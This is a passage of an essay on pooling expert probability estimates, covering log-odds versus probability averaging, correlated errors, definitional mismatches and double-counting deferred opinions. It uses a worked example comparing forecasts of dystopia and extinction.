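In *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude that no single method of combining opinions suits every occasion. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) try to work out which method suits which occasion. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several sources applies and we don't know which. Averaging log-odds is correct when, for example, the sources all report the same evidence. If each source has independent evidence, we should add the evidence instead of averaging it.

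A coin example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the last point. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the combined estimate should be 3/4, although averaging their answers would still give 2/3.

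Adding up the evidence would be a mistake for Ruth's panel, because hardly anyone would believe that ten people had found ten independent reasons to expect extinction. If everyone had started from a share of 0.5 and found separate evidence, the combined odds would be 3 × (1/4)¹⁰, and dystopia's share would be about 1 in 350,000.

Adding log-odds also requires us to know where people started. According to *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), adding them without subtracting the starting assumption counts that assumption twice. If Ruth and the experts had all started at 0.20, only Ruth would have learned anything that changed her mind, and the answer would be her 0.75. Nobody knows the right starting assumption for dystopia and extinction, which is a good reason to use an average.

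The evidence is mixed on whether averaging log-odds gives more accurate forecasts than averaging probabilities. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which forecasting tournament scores improved when researchers averaged the log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts of the same question and found that averaging log-odds didn't consistently beat averaging probabilities. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities, contrary to most forecasters who have written about this. In its example, two experts give 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%.

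Log-odds have an advantage for comparing dystopia with extinction because they give the same share whether we pool the shares or pool the probabilities of dystopia, extinction and neither. Suppose Ruth gives dystopia 3% and extinction 1%, while the experts give 2% and 8%. If we average these probabilities, with Ruth counting as much as the panel, dystopia gets 2.5% and extinction 4.5%, so dystopia's share is 0.36. But averaging the two shares gave 0.48. The first result is lower because the experts think the total risk is higher, which gives them more influence over the ranking. With log-odds, the share is 0.46 by either method.

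Ruth and the experts are probably both partly wrong. The extra influence would be reasonable if one of them were exactly right, because a catastrophe would then be evidence for the experts, who gave it a 10% chance when Ruth gave it 4%.

### If the experts meant something else by "dystopia"

Now suppose Ruth discovers that the experts used the narrow count, which leaves AI takeover with survivors out of the share altogether. One of them gives extinction an 8% chance, permanent human tyranny 2%, and AI takeover with survivors 4.5%. On the narrow count, the expert's share is 2/10, or 0.20. On the wide count, it is

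(2 + 4.5) / (2 + 4.5 + 8) = 0.45

If the other nine are in the same position, the panel's log-odds rise from −1.39 to −0.20. Counting the ten as 1.8 experts again, the pooled log-odds are

(1.10 − 1.8 × 0.20) / 2.8 = 0.26

and the share is 0.56. Ruth should now think that dystopia is more likely than extinction, although neither she nor any expert has changed their mind about the world. The earlier 0.38 combined answers to two different questions, so it wasn't a good answer to either.

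A recount can also make a disagreement larger. If Ruth had used the narrow count and the experts had used the wide one, her share on their definition would be higher than 0.75, unless she gave no chance to an AI takeover that leaves survivors.

The next table shows how the result depends on both the weighting and the recount. Ruth's own share is 0.75 throughout.

| Correlation between experts' errors | Ten experts count as | Experts say 0.20 | Experts say 0.30 | Experts say 0.45 |
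|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

If the recount moves the experts only from 0.20 to 0.30, weighting matters more than wording. The recount then changes the result by at most 10 points, while changing the correlation from 0 to 1 can change it by 22. If the recount moves the experts to 0.45, wording usually matters more, changing the result by 15 to 24 points.

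Whether extinction or dystopia comes out ahead depends on what the experts meant and how correlated their errors are. If they meant 0.20, extinction is ahead at every correlation in the table. At 0.30, dystopia is ahead only if the correlation is above about 0.75. At 0.45, dystopia is ahead unless the correlation is below about 0.09. Ruth should ask about definitions first, because a few emails could settle what the experts meant, whereas she may never find out how correlated their errors are.

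### Counting the same opinion twice

The calculations so far treat each expert's 0.20 as an independent impression. If the experts have already adjusted their answers towards one another's, Ruth will count some opinions more than once.

In Lewis's oak example, Beatrice's deference to Adam raised the average of three people's answers from 0.53 to 0.6. The error gets worse if everyone updates in turn. Suppose the third person, Charlie, would have said 0.4 on his own but averages that with the 0.8 and 0.6 he has heard, and so says 0.6 as well. Everyone after him who starts at 0.4 and averages it with all the earlier answers also says 0.6. Once ten people have spoken, the average answer is 0.62, while the average of their original impressions is 0.44. A survey would find that all ten think the tree is probably an oak, although nine of them would have said on their own that it probably isn't.

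Something similar could have happened to Ruth's panel. Suppose a famous researcher outside the panel had published a share of 0.05, and each expert averaged that estimate equally with their own impression, using log-odds. To end up at 0.20, each expert must have started at about 0.54, so all ten would have thought dystopia slightly more likely than extinction before they deferred.

Giving the panel less weight because its members' errors are correlated only partly corrects this. It reduces the influence of the 0.20 but leaves the number unchanged. If Ruth could get the ten original impressions, she could count the famous researcher once, as an eleventh expert. With the correlation still at 0.5, she would end up at 0.58 instead of 0.38.

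Ruth can cause the same problem for other people. Suppose she moves to 0.38 and tells a friend that this is her estimate. The friend assumes it reflects only Ruth's own reading of the arguments, combines it with the ten experts' opinions in the same way, and gets 0.25. The friend has now counted the experts' opinions twice and moved further without any new information.

### Reporting both numbers

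Ruth can avoid misleading her friend by saying both that her independent impression is 0.75 on the wide count and that her all-things-considered credence, after hearing from ten experts, is 0.38. Her friend can use the first number to form an opinion and the second to see what Ruth would act on. Lewis calls the first credence "by my lights" and the second credence "all things considered".

If Ruth reported only 0.75 while acting on 0.38, people might reasonably think she was insincere. If she reported only 0.38, they wouldn't know that she had found the arguments for dystopia convincing, and they might never ask her why. Surveys could easily collect both numbers. Someone who has spent ten years in a field can't fully separate what she worked out herself from what she absorbed from colleagues, but even a rough impression of her own is more useful for pooling than a number that already includes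 everyone else's views.

Moving to 0.38 doesn't mean that Ruth should stop working on dystopia. Suppose one of the two catastrophes is on its way, and there is a 0.38 chance that it is a dystopia. Each researcher who works on the right one has an independent 10% chance of finding a way to prevent it. If 19 people already work on extinction and nobody works on dystopia, Ruth would add less to the chance of success by joining them:

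0.62 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 = 0.8%

By working on dystopia, she would add

0.38 × 0.1 = 3.8%

Working on dystopia would remain the better choice for her even if its share fell to 0.12, partly because so few people work on it. The advantage would shrink as others joined her.

Lewis gives another reason to keep working on a minority view. If everyone adopted the average opinion, nobody would look for new evidence and the average would never improve. Most people who disagree with the experts will be wrong, but a field with many of them is more likely to have one who finds something important. He admits that it may be psychologically hard to spend years on an idea you think is probably mistaken, and that some of the best researchers may need to be overconfident to do it.

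He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who describes himself as a "worker ant". Sumner argues for his own views on economic policy because that helps the profession find the truth, but says that someone with the power of a dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Ruth can likewise write papers defending 0.75. But if a government asked her how to divide its budget between preventing dystopia and preventing extinction, she should start from 0.38.
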